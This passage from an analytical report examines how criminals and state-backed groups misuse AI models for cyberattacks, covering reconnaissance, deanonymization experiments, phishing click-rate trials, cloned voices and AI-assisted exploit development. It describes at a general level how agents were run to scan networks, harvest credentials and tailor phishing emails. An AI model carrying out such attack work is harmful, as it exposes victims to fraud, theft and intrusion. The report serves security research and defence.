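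The model is harder to rule out as an explanation. The score includes the model's capacity to enable harm, and Anthropic released stronger models during the year, so the same person making the same request could have scored higher in early 2026 than in early 2025. Moving from the chat window to coding tools would also have raised the score. In both cases attackers would have had better help, which is a reason for concern, but they may have had the same aims as before.

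Some evidence suggests that they did change. Use of Claude for account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist in a compromised system) rose 8.9% between the two halves, and automated theft of data rose 6.2%. Development of malware and other capabilities fell 12%, and phishing fell 8.6%. All four changes fit a shift away from preparation and towards work inside networks. But the changes are small, and Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle and write that the most common techniques hardly changed. Anthropic's shorter summary of the study omits that qualification.

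The shift also looks too small to explain the jump in scores. If each half contained 416 accounts, about 94 more accounts scored above the threshold, but only 54 used Claude for lateral movement all year. Other work inside networks, such as stealing stored passwords, must explain some of the difference, but changes in detection, models and interfaces probably explain much of it.

The drift towards work inside networks is probably real, but the factor of 1.7 is a poor measure of its size. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Google, which monitors a different model, has since reported a move in a similar direction, from basic prompting to more autonomous use in live operations. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a set of accounts chosen for their detail cannot show it.

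### Four in five used a coding agent

About 80% of the accounts Anthropic studied misused Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. In 2024, by contrast, the typical picture was of a spy copying answers by hand from a chat window.

This makes the list of tasks harder to interpret. "Developing malware" could mean anything from asking for one function to having the tool write, run and fix a whole program, so the figure combines AI assistance with work done by agents.

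The 80% does not mean that agents carried out 80% of the attacks. Someone can use Claude Code to write a program on his own laptop without ever giving the agent access to a victim's systems, and the low figure for lateral movement suggests that many did little more than that. The share may also be inflated because Anthropic chose accounts with full records, and a tool that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a short chat.

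Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between people who used only the chat window, only programmatic access or only coding tools. The interface is itself part of the risk score, so either it adds little or the chat users scored higher on other parts. In any case, we can't tell how much of the work an attacker left to an agentic tool just from knowing that he had one.

That helps to reconcile two accounts from 2026 that seem to conflict. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) described attacks that typically still had a human in the loop, with AI speeding up research, lures, malware and the sorting of stolen data. In September, Anthropic wrote that AI had directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations it described, but it had picked its most notable and novel cases and said they were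 not typical.

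## What does AI add to reconnaissance?

Reading was the slow part of reconnaissance for the gang in the bed firm example, because scanners already did much of the probing. A language model reads quickly and in many languages, so it can save more labour in reading than in scanning.

### Learning about people and organisations

Companies rarely publish a full chart of who reports to whom, so an outsider has to piece one together from professional profiles, press releases and job adverts. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who asked models to do this for departments of large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and to work out which outside firms those companies dealt with. A phisher can use such a chart to identify who can move money or open sensitive systems. A careful attacker would still have to check it, because a model can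 produce a plausible head of payroll who doesn't exist.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's cases from February 2026 are better evidence, because some of them connect a Gemini query to a later attack. A group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards it sent phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. The link is looser for Temp.HEX, a group based in China, which used Gemini to compile details on individuals, some of them in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google didn't see it attack those people as a result, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. Even for UNC6418, we can't tell whether the group could have found the same addresses with a search engine.

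Other groups wanted a believable reason to contact their targets. APT42, which works for the Iranian government, researched its targets' possible business partners. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, looked up defence and cybersecurity companies, their technical jobs and the salaries. A real recruiter would want the same salary figures, and Google's analysts say the line between professional research and reconnaissance is blurred here. They thought AI let attackers move from research to targeting faster and on a broader scale, but they had seen no breakthrough in what government-backed groups could do.

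North Korea's undercover IT workers research the job market instead of a victim. They apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Those who are hired draw a salary and get access to the company's systems. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that one group, Jasper Sleet, used AI tools to read adverts for software and IT jobs and summarise the required skills. The group then tailored its invented applicants to the adverts. It also asked AI for lists of names and email formats that would suit an applicant of a given nationality. North Korean groups also researched which certificates employers wanted and which tools people in an industry normally use.

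Someone who had never worked abroad used to need a lot of reading or a knowledgeable friend to get such details right. With a model, one worker can prepare many applicants and, once hired, keep using it to answer colleagues and write code. Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with the scheme, which suggests how large it is but not how much of that is due to AI.

### Learning about systems

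After a scan, attackers still had to make sense of the results, which was slow when the network ran unfamiliar products. Microsoft found attackers using models as research assistants at this stage. After breaking in, they used them to summarise logs, settings and folder structures, explain unfamiliar software and suggest which machines were worth reaching, though people still chose the targets.

Attackers also try to use AI to find facts about a system that aren't on the network. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one attacker try to find out the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer, including by asking an AI model for photographs of the person using it. Google doesn't report that this worked. Attackers often look for this information before making an exploit for a particular machine, and finding it by hand would mean searching many photographs for a logo.

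In other cases the model both ran the tools and read their output. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report used AI to identify email and remote-login systems, and scanned those of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. A Chinese-speaking group in the same report kept agents searching for exposed systems in a continuous loop, using each round's findings to widen the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese group whose agent switched between scanning tools by itself while studying a Japanese technology firm.

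Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises a case from Google's September report in which reconnaissance is hard to separate from the attack. A criminal who had got into a cloud environment used a coding chatbot and written instructions for an agent to build and run a mass password-harvesting campaign in under six hours. The agent handled the scanning and repaired faults as they came up. This is roughly where AI assistance ends, because nobody is choosing the next step by hand.

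### Sorting what attackers collect or steal

An intruder can copy a hundred thousand emails in an afternoon, but reading them used to take a team weeks, so much of what thieves took must have gone unread. Anthropic reports that the Russian group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Microsoft found that criminals also use models to pick out the most damaging records, then use the results to decide how much ransom to demand. Morris mentions a Google case in which a system built around an agent managed more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets.

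Attackers also need to sort public material. The Chinese-speaking group ran thirteen agents on a schedule to download public pages such as American military contract notices. A separate program summarised and scored the results in the style of an intelligence report. Junior analysts do this work in an intelligence service. Anthropic believes that at least two of the group's members were undergraduates.

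AI's role is easiest to overstate in the largest search in Anthropic's report. A French-speaking criminal, suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, searched 1.8 million Android apps for access keys. The operator used ten cloud machines to download the apps, took them apart and scanned them with TruffleHog, an existing tool for finding such secrets. Keys that worked went straight to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types of source. A second program, which collected email addresses from organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub, fed a supply of stolen GitHub tokens. Together, the two programs supplied the credentials for most of the operator's confirmed break-ins.

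Downloading, unpacking and scanning apps does not require a language model, and Anthropic doesn't attribute any of those steps to Claude. Claude probably helped write and maintain the software that connected them. This is a reasonable guess because the same operator used AI to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. If it is right, AI saved programming time, and the scale came from cloud computers and a scanner that anyone could already use.

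AI did far more for another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, who broke into a software provider and reached the data of about 200 of its customers. The stolen data included more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, taken from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work" in this theft, a remark that does not apply to the 1.8 million apps.

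### What experiments have measured

None of these cases includes a measurement of how well the model did. Researchers have measured two related abilities: guessing facts about people from their writing and matching anonymous accounts to their owners.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight attributes of the writers, including age, location, income and occupation. The best result was about 85% correct with one guess and 95% with three. GPT-4 inferred that one writer lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there, on the way to work.

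The researchers took about 112 hours to label the profiles themselves. They estimate that the models did the same job 240 times faster, which would be roughly half an hour, and at a hundredth of the cost. But they graded the models against their own labels, which they had not checked with the Reddit users. If a profile misled the human and the model in the same way, the model's answer counted as correct. About a quarter of the labels concerned the writer's sex, where even a blind guess is often right. The researchers had also picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details.

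The models in that study are now old, but there has been little research on the question. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI and privacy, found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with this kind of indirect inference. It also describes a trend from April 2025 in which people gave ChatGPT photographs of dim bars and street corners, which the model often located correctly. That doesn't establish an accuracy rate, and people are more likely to share the successes.

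*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get from personal details, such as a person's job and city, to their name. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave what was left to an AI agent that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers write that the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they didn't time one.

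A larger test ran in the opposite direction, from a known person to an anonymous account. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They report precision, the share of the system's guesses that were right, and recall, the share of all the people for whom it found the right account. The results with precision held at 99%, so that only about one guess in a hundred was wrong, were:

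| Method | Right account found (recall) |
|---|---|
| Older method without a language model | 0.1% |
| AI search by similarity only | 4.4% |
| AI search, with models weighing up the candidates | 45.1% |

The older method found about one person, and the full system about 445. But the older method is a weak baseline. Its inventors built it to match tables of film ratings, so Lermen and colleagues had to adapt it by representing each person as a list of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. The gap shows that software can now do something with ordinary prose that it previously couldn't, but it is a poor measure of how far AI surpasses a patient human.

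People who have written more are much easier to match. In another test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and more specialised ones, then tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These people were probably easier to find than most, because someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't hiding and may have been less careful about what they post. Everyone in the LinkedIn test also had an account to find, whereas an attacker can't know whether the accounts clerk has ever used Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues tried to allow for this by calculating that, if only one person in 10,000 on Reddit had a match, their system would still find about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision.

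The researchers also tried the agent on Anthropic's published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which had been partly redacted to protect the scientists. For the 33 who discussed their past research, the agent proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be correct. There was no answer key, so that count relies on their own checking.

The experiments are strong evidence that models can profile people cheaply from their writing, but much weaker evidence about attacks. The attackers in Google's and Microsoft's cases seldom needed to unmask anyone, because they mostly asked about companies or about people whose names they already had. The LinkedIn test comes closest to what the gang might want, because an employee's anonymous posts could contain complaints about the firm's old login server. But nobody in these studies went on to break into anything. In a study that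 Lermen and colleagues cite, Heiding and colleagues had agents build profiles of people from public sources, and the profiles were comprehensive for 88% of the targets. That figure doesn't measure whether messages based on such profiles deceive more people.

### Wasn't all this public already?

The accounts clerk put her job title online herself, and anyone could have read it. Lermen and colleagues write that their models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice. But they argue that the labour needed to identify people used to protect them, even if most of the information was never secret. They call this practical obscurity, meaning that people could in theory be identified but hardly anyone would go to the trouble.

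I would expect the reply to hold for some victims and not for others.

Spy services already paid people to study ministers and drone engineers, so for such targets AI mainly saves salaries. But no gang would have had a person investigate all four hundred employees of the hospital-bed firm, which at two hours each would take 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. With AI, it would cost $1 to $4 per employee, or $400 to $1,600 in total.

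The gang may need only one clerk's profile, though, rather than four hundred, and finding her job title took a few minutes even before AI. AI saves more time when the information is scattered over many pages, when it is in a language the attacker can't read, or when the gang wants to repeat the search at a thousand firms.

A model can also infer information that wasn't already public. The commuter in Melbourne had published a remark about traffic without naming her city. In the Hacker News experiment, only clues to the users' identities remained after the researchers removed the links.

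The objection applies even less to stolen data, but the work needed to use such data also protected people. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude in a campaign against European political parties and connected organisations. Anthropic describes a search engine that this one person built with AI's help and filled with tens of millions of rows from earlier data breaches and the campaign's own break-ins. Much of the older material was already in circulation, but using it meant obtaining the files and matching records that were laid out differently. The hacktivist put the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

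## Does AI make phishing work better, or only cheaper?

Once the gang knows who pays the invoices at the bed firm, somebody still has to write to her. A model could help in several ways. Its email might be more persuasive, so that a larger share of recipients do what the attacker wants. It might be in better Danish than anyone in the gang can write. It might mention the clerk's suppliers and colleagues, which isn't possible in a mass mailing. Even if the email is no better than the gang's own, the model may still write it with less work, or write thousands.

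Researchers usually measure how persuasive phishing emails are by sending simulated ones and counting how many people click on the link. Several have compared AI with human writers this way and timed both. We learn less from these experiments about how much AI helps attackers write in a language they don't know, because the human writers were experienced professionals working in languages they knew. A gang that can't write Danish, for example, may gain more from AI than any of the results suggest.

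### Experiments up to 2024

Early work focused on cost. For *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's models to write individual emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages, for a fraction of a cent each. He calculated that an early Claude model could write a thousand for $10 in under two hours. He never sent the emails, so nobody knows whether they would have worked, and he admits that parts of them were exaggerated or contrived.

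Hazell's economic argument holds up better today than his emails do. Once attackers can cheaply research ordinary employees as well as ministers, cheap writing makes it worth sending each of them a personal message.

Later in 2023 IBM's team of professional attackers, X-Force Red, tested itself against ChatGPT. It sent one email by each to 800 employees of a healthcare company, according to SecurityWeek. 14% of recipients clicked on the human email and 11% on ChatGPT's, as ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported. Employees also reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious more often (59% compared with 52%), according to NetSec.news' *Generative AI Saves Phishers 16 Hours per Campaign*.

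The difference in labour was much larger. Stephanie Carruthers of X-Force Red wrote on IBM's site Security Intelligence that her team normally needs about 16 hours to build a phishing email, while ChatGPT produced one in five minutes from five prompts. Her team spent part of those 16 hours on research and wrote about a real staff programme it had found at the company. ChatGPT had only general information about the industry and chose a broad topic.

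IBM's experiment was a weak test of who writes better phishing emails. If the two emails had been equally good, a gap of three points or more would still have appeared about 7% of the time. IBM also used only one email from each side, so it was comparing those two emails more than AI and human writers in general.

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test on the roughly 9,000 employees of an American university. It studied lateral phishing, in which the message seems to come from a colleague whose account the attacker has taken over. The AI-written emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals, and significantly better when they were about a current event at the university.

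In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) had a model tailor an email to each recipient, which neither IBM nor Bethany and colleagues did. Their tool searched the web for information about each volunteer, wrote a profile and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email to fit it. They randomly divided the 101 volunteers into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12%, emails by human experts from 54%, fully automated AI emails from 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked and corrected from 56%.

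AI had apparently caught up with the experts, but each group had only about 25 people. The three more successful groups got 13 or 14 clicks each, and AI's true click rate could have been up to 28 percentage points above or below the experts'. The comparison was also uneven because the AI wrote a different email for each person, while the experts sent their whole group one email about an interdisciplinary research project.

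The emails behind these click rates date from 2024, although *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported the same rates in a journal in June 2026.

### Trials since then

In 2025 Reuters worked with Heiding to test AI-written phishing emails on older people, who lose a lot of money to online fraud. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most convincing. Heiding sent several of these to each of 108 volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, and four of the nine emails got no clicks. Carrier Management (2025) republished the full Reuters report.

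Reuters compared this with a figure from the email security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. Proofpoint counted emails, while Reuters seems to have counted people, so the two figures don't show that AI doubled the success rate. If each volunteer received three emails and nobody clicked twice, a rate of 11% per person would be under 4% per email. The test showed that chatbots can write phishing emails that work on some older people. But it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it provides little evidence about whether chatbots write them better than a person would.

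*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative trial. It tested the 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's regular phishing training. Starting with only an email address, the software searched for it on the web, read the first five results, summarised what it found about the person and wrote an email tailored to them.

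For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing experience wrote tailored emails to 100 employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The remaining employees got a generic email, either adapted from a human-written template or written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
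| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the emails tailored by AI, because they divide by the emails sent in that one case.)

Generic emails worked almost equally well whether the person or the software wrote them, which agrees with the earlier tests. Tailoring made a large difference, and the person was much better at it than the software.

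In an experiment by Czybik and colleagues, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among people with a web presence. The researchers write that it almost tripled the rate, but this probably overstates the effect. The software could only tailor emails to people it could find on the web, while most of the generic emails went to people it couldn't find, and the two groups behave differently. The factor of 1.8 comes from a comparison with 600 people with a web presence who were sent generic emails as a check, around 6% of whom clicked.

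More information about a person didn't help either. Over 12% of people with short or medium-length profiles clicked on the tailored email, compared with only 6.3% of those with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails and found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from them, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. A gang that collects everything it can find about the clerk could end up with a vaguer email.

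The researchers ran small models on their own hardware, as an attacker might do to keep AI companies from seeing the requests. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles. A leading model from 2026 would therefore probably get more than 10.4%, but we can't tell from the trial whether it would reach the human's 24.2%.

### Why the click rates differ so much

AI emails got clicks from 54% of Heiding's volunteers and 10% of the staff in Braunschweig. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers recruited participants and what they told them. Heiding's study came first, so improvement in models over time can't explain the gap, although it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was certainly a stronger writer than the small models in Braunschweig.

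Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists and offered them a $5 gift card. Volunteers stated their university and field when they signed up, and the researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They were therefore more likely to open an email about their field than an office worker who wasn't expecting one. Their answers also made it easier for the tool to find the right person.

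The staff in Braunschweig, by contrast, had not volunteered. Unlike the targets of a real attack, they were warned a week before the first phishing email that an exercise was coming and told to delete anything suspicious. The university also trains its staff regularly. The warning and the training probably lowered the click rate.

The choice of control message matters as much. Heiding and colleagues took a phishing email from their own inboxes, found that many email programs blocked it, and rewrote it until all the programs they tested accepted it. When they write that AI did 350% better than the control, they are comparing a carefully written email with one that nobody designed to persuade. The experts' shared email beat the control by the same margin without any AI.

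Most of the experiments also measure only clicks. A click gives the gang nothing unless the clerk enters her password or opens a file. Bethany and colleagues did record who entered login details. They also cite an older study of real phishing websites by Oest and colleagues, in which at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later had fraudulent transactions. If the same rate applied in Braunschweig, about 24 of the 330 people who clicked would have become victims.

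Phishing emails also have to get past filters, but the university in Braunschweig set its filter to let the test emails through. In two months, the filters at Bethany's university caught 18,693 phishing attempts and missed 934, or about 5%. A click rate measured without filters could therefore be twenty times too high for ordinary phishing. The correction may be much smaller for tailored phishing, because Czybik and colleagues later ran 3,949 of their emails past the Braunschweig filter and it flagged one. Human-written emails got through just as easily, so the AI-written ones had no advantage here. The researchers used new domains and included no malicious files, and they point out that a filter could have learned to recognise their sender names once a campaign was under way.

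Some researchers avoid these problems by not targeting anyone. Because of ethical concerns about attacking individuals, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate either AI-written emails or real phishing emails, mixed with harmless ones. Ratings help judge whether an email is plausible, but studying an email for signs of fraud is different from trying to clear an inbox.

### People deceived per hour

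Even if AI is no more persuasive than a person, the gang may deceive more people in the time it has. The number of clicks per hour of work is the number of emails someone can prepare in an hour multiplied by the click rate:

clicks per hour = (60 ÷ minutes of work per email) × click rate

Heiding and colleagues allow 30 minutes for an expert to research a target and write an email, and one minute for AI. In Braunschweig the researcher took seven minutes per email. The software took about 45 seconds of computer time and no human time, but a careful attacker would probably check each email before sending it, so the table assumes one minute for that.

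| Trial and writer | Minutes of work per email | Click rate | Clicks per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding, expert | 30 | 54% | 1.1 |
| Heiding, AI | 1 | 54% | 32 |
| Braunschweig, person | 7 | 24.2% | 2.1 |
| Braunschweig, AI | 1 | 10.4% | 6.2 |

When AI is as persuasive as a human, it gets thirty times as many clicks per hour because it is thirty times faster. In Braunschweig, AI was less than half as persuasive as the human but still got three times as many clicks per hour. At the speeds recorded there, AI's click rate could have fallen to 3.5% before the human got more clicks per hour.

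The factor of thirty assumes that the expert writes a new email for each target, but Heiding's experts used one email for all of theirs. If that email took 30 minutes to write, its 13 clicks work out to 26 per hour of work, almost as many as AI. One good email can suit a group of students who all want research jobs. AI saves the most work when the targets have little in common because, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge, one email can't suit them all.

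AI saves hardly any labour per recipient in the crudest mass phishing. If a criminal spent 16 hours writing an email, as IBM's team did, and sent it to a million people, the writing would take 0.06 seconds per person. The criminal would gain more from better language or from many different versions that are harder to filter.

AI doesn't save much time on a single small target either. Suppose the gang wants a 90% chance that at least one person at the bed firm clicks, the Braunschweig rates apply, and people decide independently. The gang then needs nine emails by a skilled human or about 21 by AI. The human takes about an hour and the computer a quarter of an hour, so AI saves the gang 47 minutes. Across a thousand such firms, it saves nearly 800 hours.

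Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The estimate depends on how often a click earns the attacker money. They had no good data on this, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%. They also left out the time it takes to exploit a victim after the click, which AI phishing doesn't shorten.

They estimated 260 hours of work to build the tool. At the middle conversion rate, an attacker would need to target 10,213 people before building the tool paid as well as an ordinary job in a low-wage country. Coding assistants have probably cut the hours considerably since 2024, which would also reduce the number of targets an attacker needs.

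### What arrives in real inboxes

AI phishing is often worse in real attacks than in the experiments. Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, published on 4 December 2026, describes the reality behind the warnings about AI and email attacks as "much sloppier". *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports examples that Proofpoint researcher Selena Larson had presented in Dublin the month before.

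Her main case is a group that Proofpoint calls TA4903. It specialises in business email compromise, fraud in which the attacker poses as someone the victim does business with, much as the gang does with the steel supplier. For years it impersonated American government bodies with sophisticated emails. Since it began using AI, its emails often don't match their own subject lines or attachments, and some have no text at all. It also uses AI coding tools to build its fake websites, which have such similar colours and layouts that they have become easier to recognise.

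Larson thinks flawless language can also be a disadvantage, because real colleagues make spelling mistakes and a polished email may look odd. That is plausible for a message that claims to be from a colleague, but less so for a fake invoice.

The Proofpoint researcher called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Proofpoint sells protection against phishing, so she has little commercial reason to play the threat down, which makes her more credible. But her evidence is limited because AI is easiest to recognise in an email, as in code, when the attacker has been careless, so a collection of known AI phishing will contain too many failures. Coker also gives no click rates for TA4903, and a group that sends worse emails to many more people may still make more money.

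Proofpoint has also described the problem differently. In October, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) described AI-written phishing that lacks the usual warning signs and presented Proofpoint's method for catching it. Both accounts can be true of different attackers, though unlike Larson's, the October one came with a product.

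Former scam workers give better evidence on language. Three people whom criminals had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and find believable answers to victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, called it the scammers' most-used AI tool. Their three accounts don't show how many more victims this produced, but the workers had to keep up long conversations with strangers abroad, and none of the click experiments measured that kind of help. Sophos takes a similar view based on its own investigations, that AI adds scale and better language to deceptions that already worked.

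If AI makes phishing so cheap, there should be more of it, but the counts are hard to reconcile. Proofpoint detected 1.5 times as much phishing worldwide in 2026 as in 2025, according to *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026). But Microsoft's count of email threats fell from 2.9 billion in January 2026 to 2.6 billion in March. The fastest-growing method in Microsoft's data was phishing with QR codes, which takes no skill with language. Phishing also became less common among the accounts that Anthropic banned for misuse.

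AI translation can't fully explain the rise in phishing that Proofpoint measured in Europe. Phishing there grew 4.5-fold, and Europeans clicked on 8.3 of every 100 threats that reached them, compared with 2.0 worldwide. AI could have opened Europe to attackers who had avoided it because they couldn't write Danish or Polish, but the sharpest increase was in the United Kingdom, where phishing grew sixfold and attackers had never needed a translator.

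Daniel Blackford, who leads threat research at Proofpoint, said in November that he had thought attackers' use of AI was overhyped until the previous year, but that most attackers had started using coding assistants and other AI in the previous six to eight months. This fits with Larson's account, since attackers can adopt tools quickly and still use them badly.

### How much phishing does AI write?

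Vendors have published very high figures for the share of phishing that is AI-generated. The best-known recent figure is 56%, from the security training company Hoxhunt. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI-Generated Phishing Attacks Surged by 14X*, this was the share in December 2025 among attacks that had got past email filters and that people in Hoxhunt's own network had reported. For several years before that, the share had been between 1% and 4%.

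Hoxhunt's network has more than four million users, according to SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*, but the 56% figure is a share of reported emails, not of all phishing. Employees in IBM's test reported the AI email more often than the human one. If people generally do that, a count of reports will overstate AI's share. A jump from 4% to 56% over one holiday season is also very sudden for a change in criminals' habits. A few large campaigns could have caused it, or a change in how Hoxhunt recognises AI text.

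ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 83%. The software company Kaseya took this figure from other industry research, so it isn't a separate measurement by Kaseya and doesn't support the 56%.

The security company Huntress inferred that attackers were using AI because it found no two identical phishing messages across hundreds of incidents, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). The attacks used device-code phishing, in which the victim lets the attacker's device in by entering a code on a genuine login page. These attacks rose by 1,380% in the first four months of 2026 compared with the second half of 2025. Huntress connects much of the rise to criminal subscription services that combine AI with ready-made phishing kits. Generative AI is a likely source of so many different messages, although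 a simple program that swaps names and phrases can also avoid exact repeats. The kits may explain more of the growth than the writing does, because they also supply the servers and fake pages.

### Cloned voices

The gang could also phone the clerk in her boss's voice, using software that imitates a person's voice from recordings. Sophos lists live fraud and impersonating executives among the current criminal uses of such software, though as categories rather than individual cases. Its researchers also found adverts for voice bots that hold phone conversations by themselves. Buyers praised how natural the bots sounded, but reviews on a criminal forum are weak evidence.

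Phone fraud is growing in importance. Sophos cites Mandiant's 2026 report, in which voice phishing was the second most common way into victims' networks, at 11%, while email phishing had fallen to 6%. These figures don't show how many callers used AI. A confident person can pose as the IT department without it, and IBM had already found that adding phone calls made targeted phishing campaigns three times as effective.

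In the fraud that Sophos describes in most detail, the gang used AI mainly as a selling point. A victim in Britain spent months in group chats about a supposedly AI-powered investment platform and lost hundreds of thousands of pounds. A different person played each invented investor in the chats, apparently from a script. When the victim worried about keeping almost £20,000 in cash at home, the gang sent a courier to collect it within 24 hours.

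## How far does AI speed the finding and exploiting of flaws?

The gang could also get into the bed firm without deceiving anyone, by exploiting a flaw in the firm's remote-login server. This can involve four jobs, and AI helps more with some than with others.

To exploit a known flaw, attackers first have to understand it. Public notices about flaws are often short, so attackers compare the software before and after the fix to see what changed. If they want a flaw that nobody has published, they have to find it in the software's code. They then have to write the exploit. Finding an input that crashes the program is only an early step, because the exploit has to make the program run the attackers' own commands. The exploit also has to work reliably, because an attacker may get only one attempt, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

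AI models suit much of this work, partly because they can work out what code is meant to do. Among older automatic tools, a fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and waits for a crash, and a static analyser searches code for patterns that are usually dangerous. Neither compares what the code does with what its author intended, so both can miss code that runs without error but lets the wrong person in. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, leading models are getting better at inferring a developer's intention and noticing where the code contradicts it, although they still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies.

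Automatic checking also helps. Software can detect whether a program has crashed, so a model can make hundreds of attempts and discard the failures unsupervised. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic once sent 112 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were real. Most of the flaws in their work are errors in how a program handles memory, which existing software detects very accurately. Mistakes in a program's logic are harder to check automatically, because somebody has to decide what the program should have done.

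### Flaws that attackers found or studied with AI

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Prominent criminals were planning together to use it against many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in.

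The attackers still needed a valid username and password. To use the exploit against the bed firm, the gang would first have had to phish or buy an administrator's login. But the extra step exists to protect people whose passwords have leaked, so the exploit could have been very valuable to anyone with many stolen passwords.

Google's analysts had "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. Their evidence is stronger for the exploit. Besides the tutorial-style comments and the invented severity score, the script had detailed help menus and a textbook layout. The main clue that a model helped find the flaw is the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust that the developer had built into the code. Models are good at finding this kind of contradiction, but a patient human reviewer could have found it too.

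Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, and the two worked together to disrupt the operation. This may have stopped the attackers from using the exploit, so we can't tell how well their plan would have worked.

The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to AI to analyse published flaws one after another and test sample exploits for them. Google's analysts think managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. They don't report how many of the exploits worked, or whether APT45 attacked anyone with them.

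According to Anthropic, the Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduate members had agents study the software of network devices around the clock, write exploits for suspected flaws and try them on copies in the group's own lab. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. It is unclear how many were real, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and had working exploits for several families of network devices. It tried exploits on devices belonging to governments in several countries.

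The two students weren't beginners. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. But the group used ordinary Claude models, not the more capable Mythos models.

The same report describes the result of a smaller case more clearly. The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties used Claude to write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and Claude helped build a test environment in the same session. The exploit worked on at least four victims' websites. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist found the flaw.

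### From a published fix to an exploit

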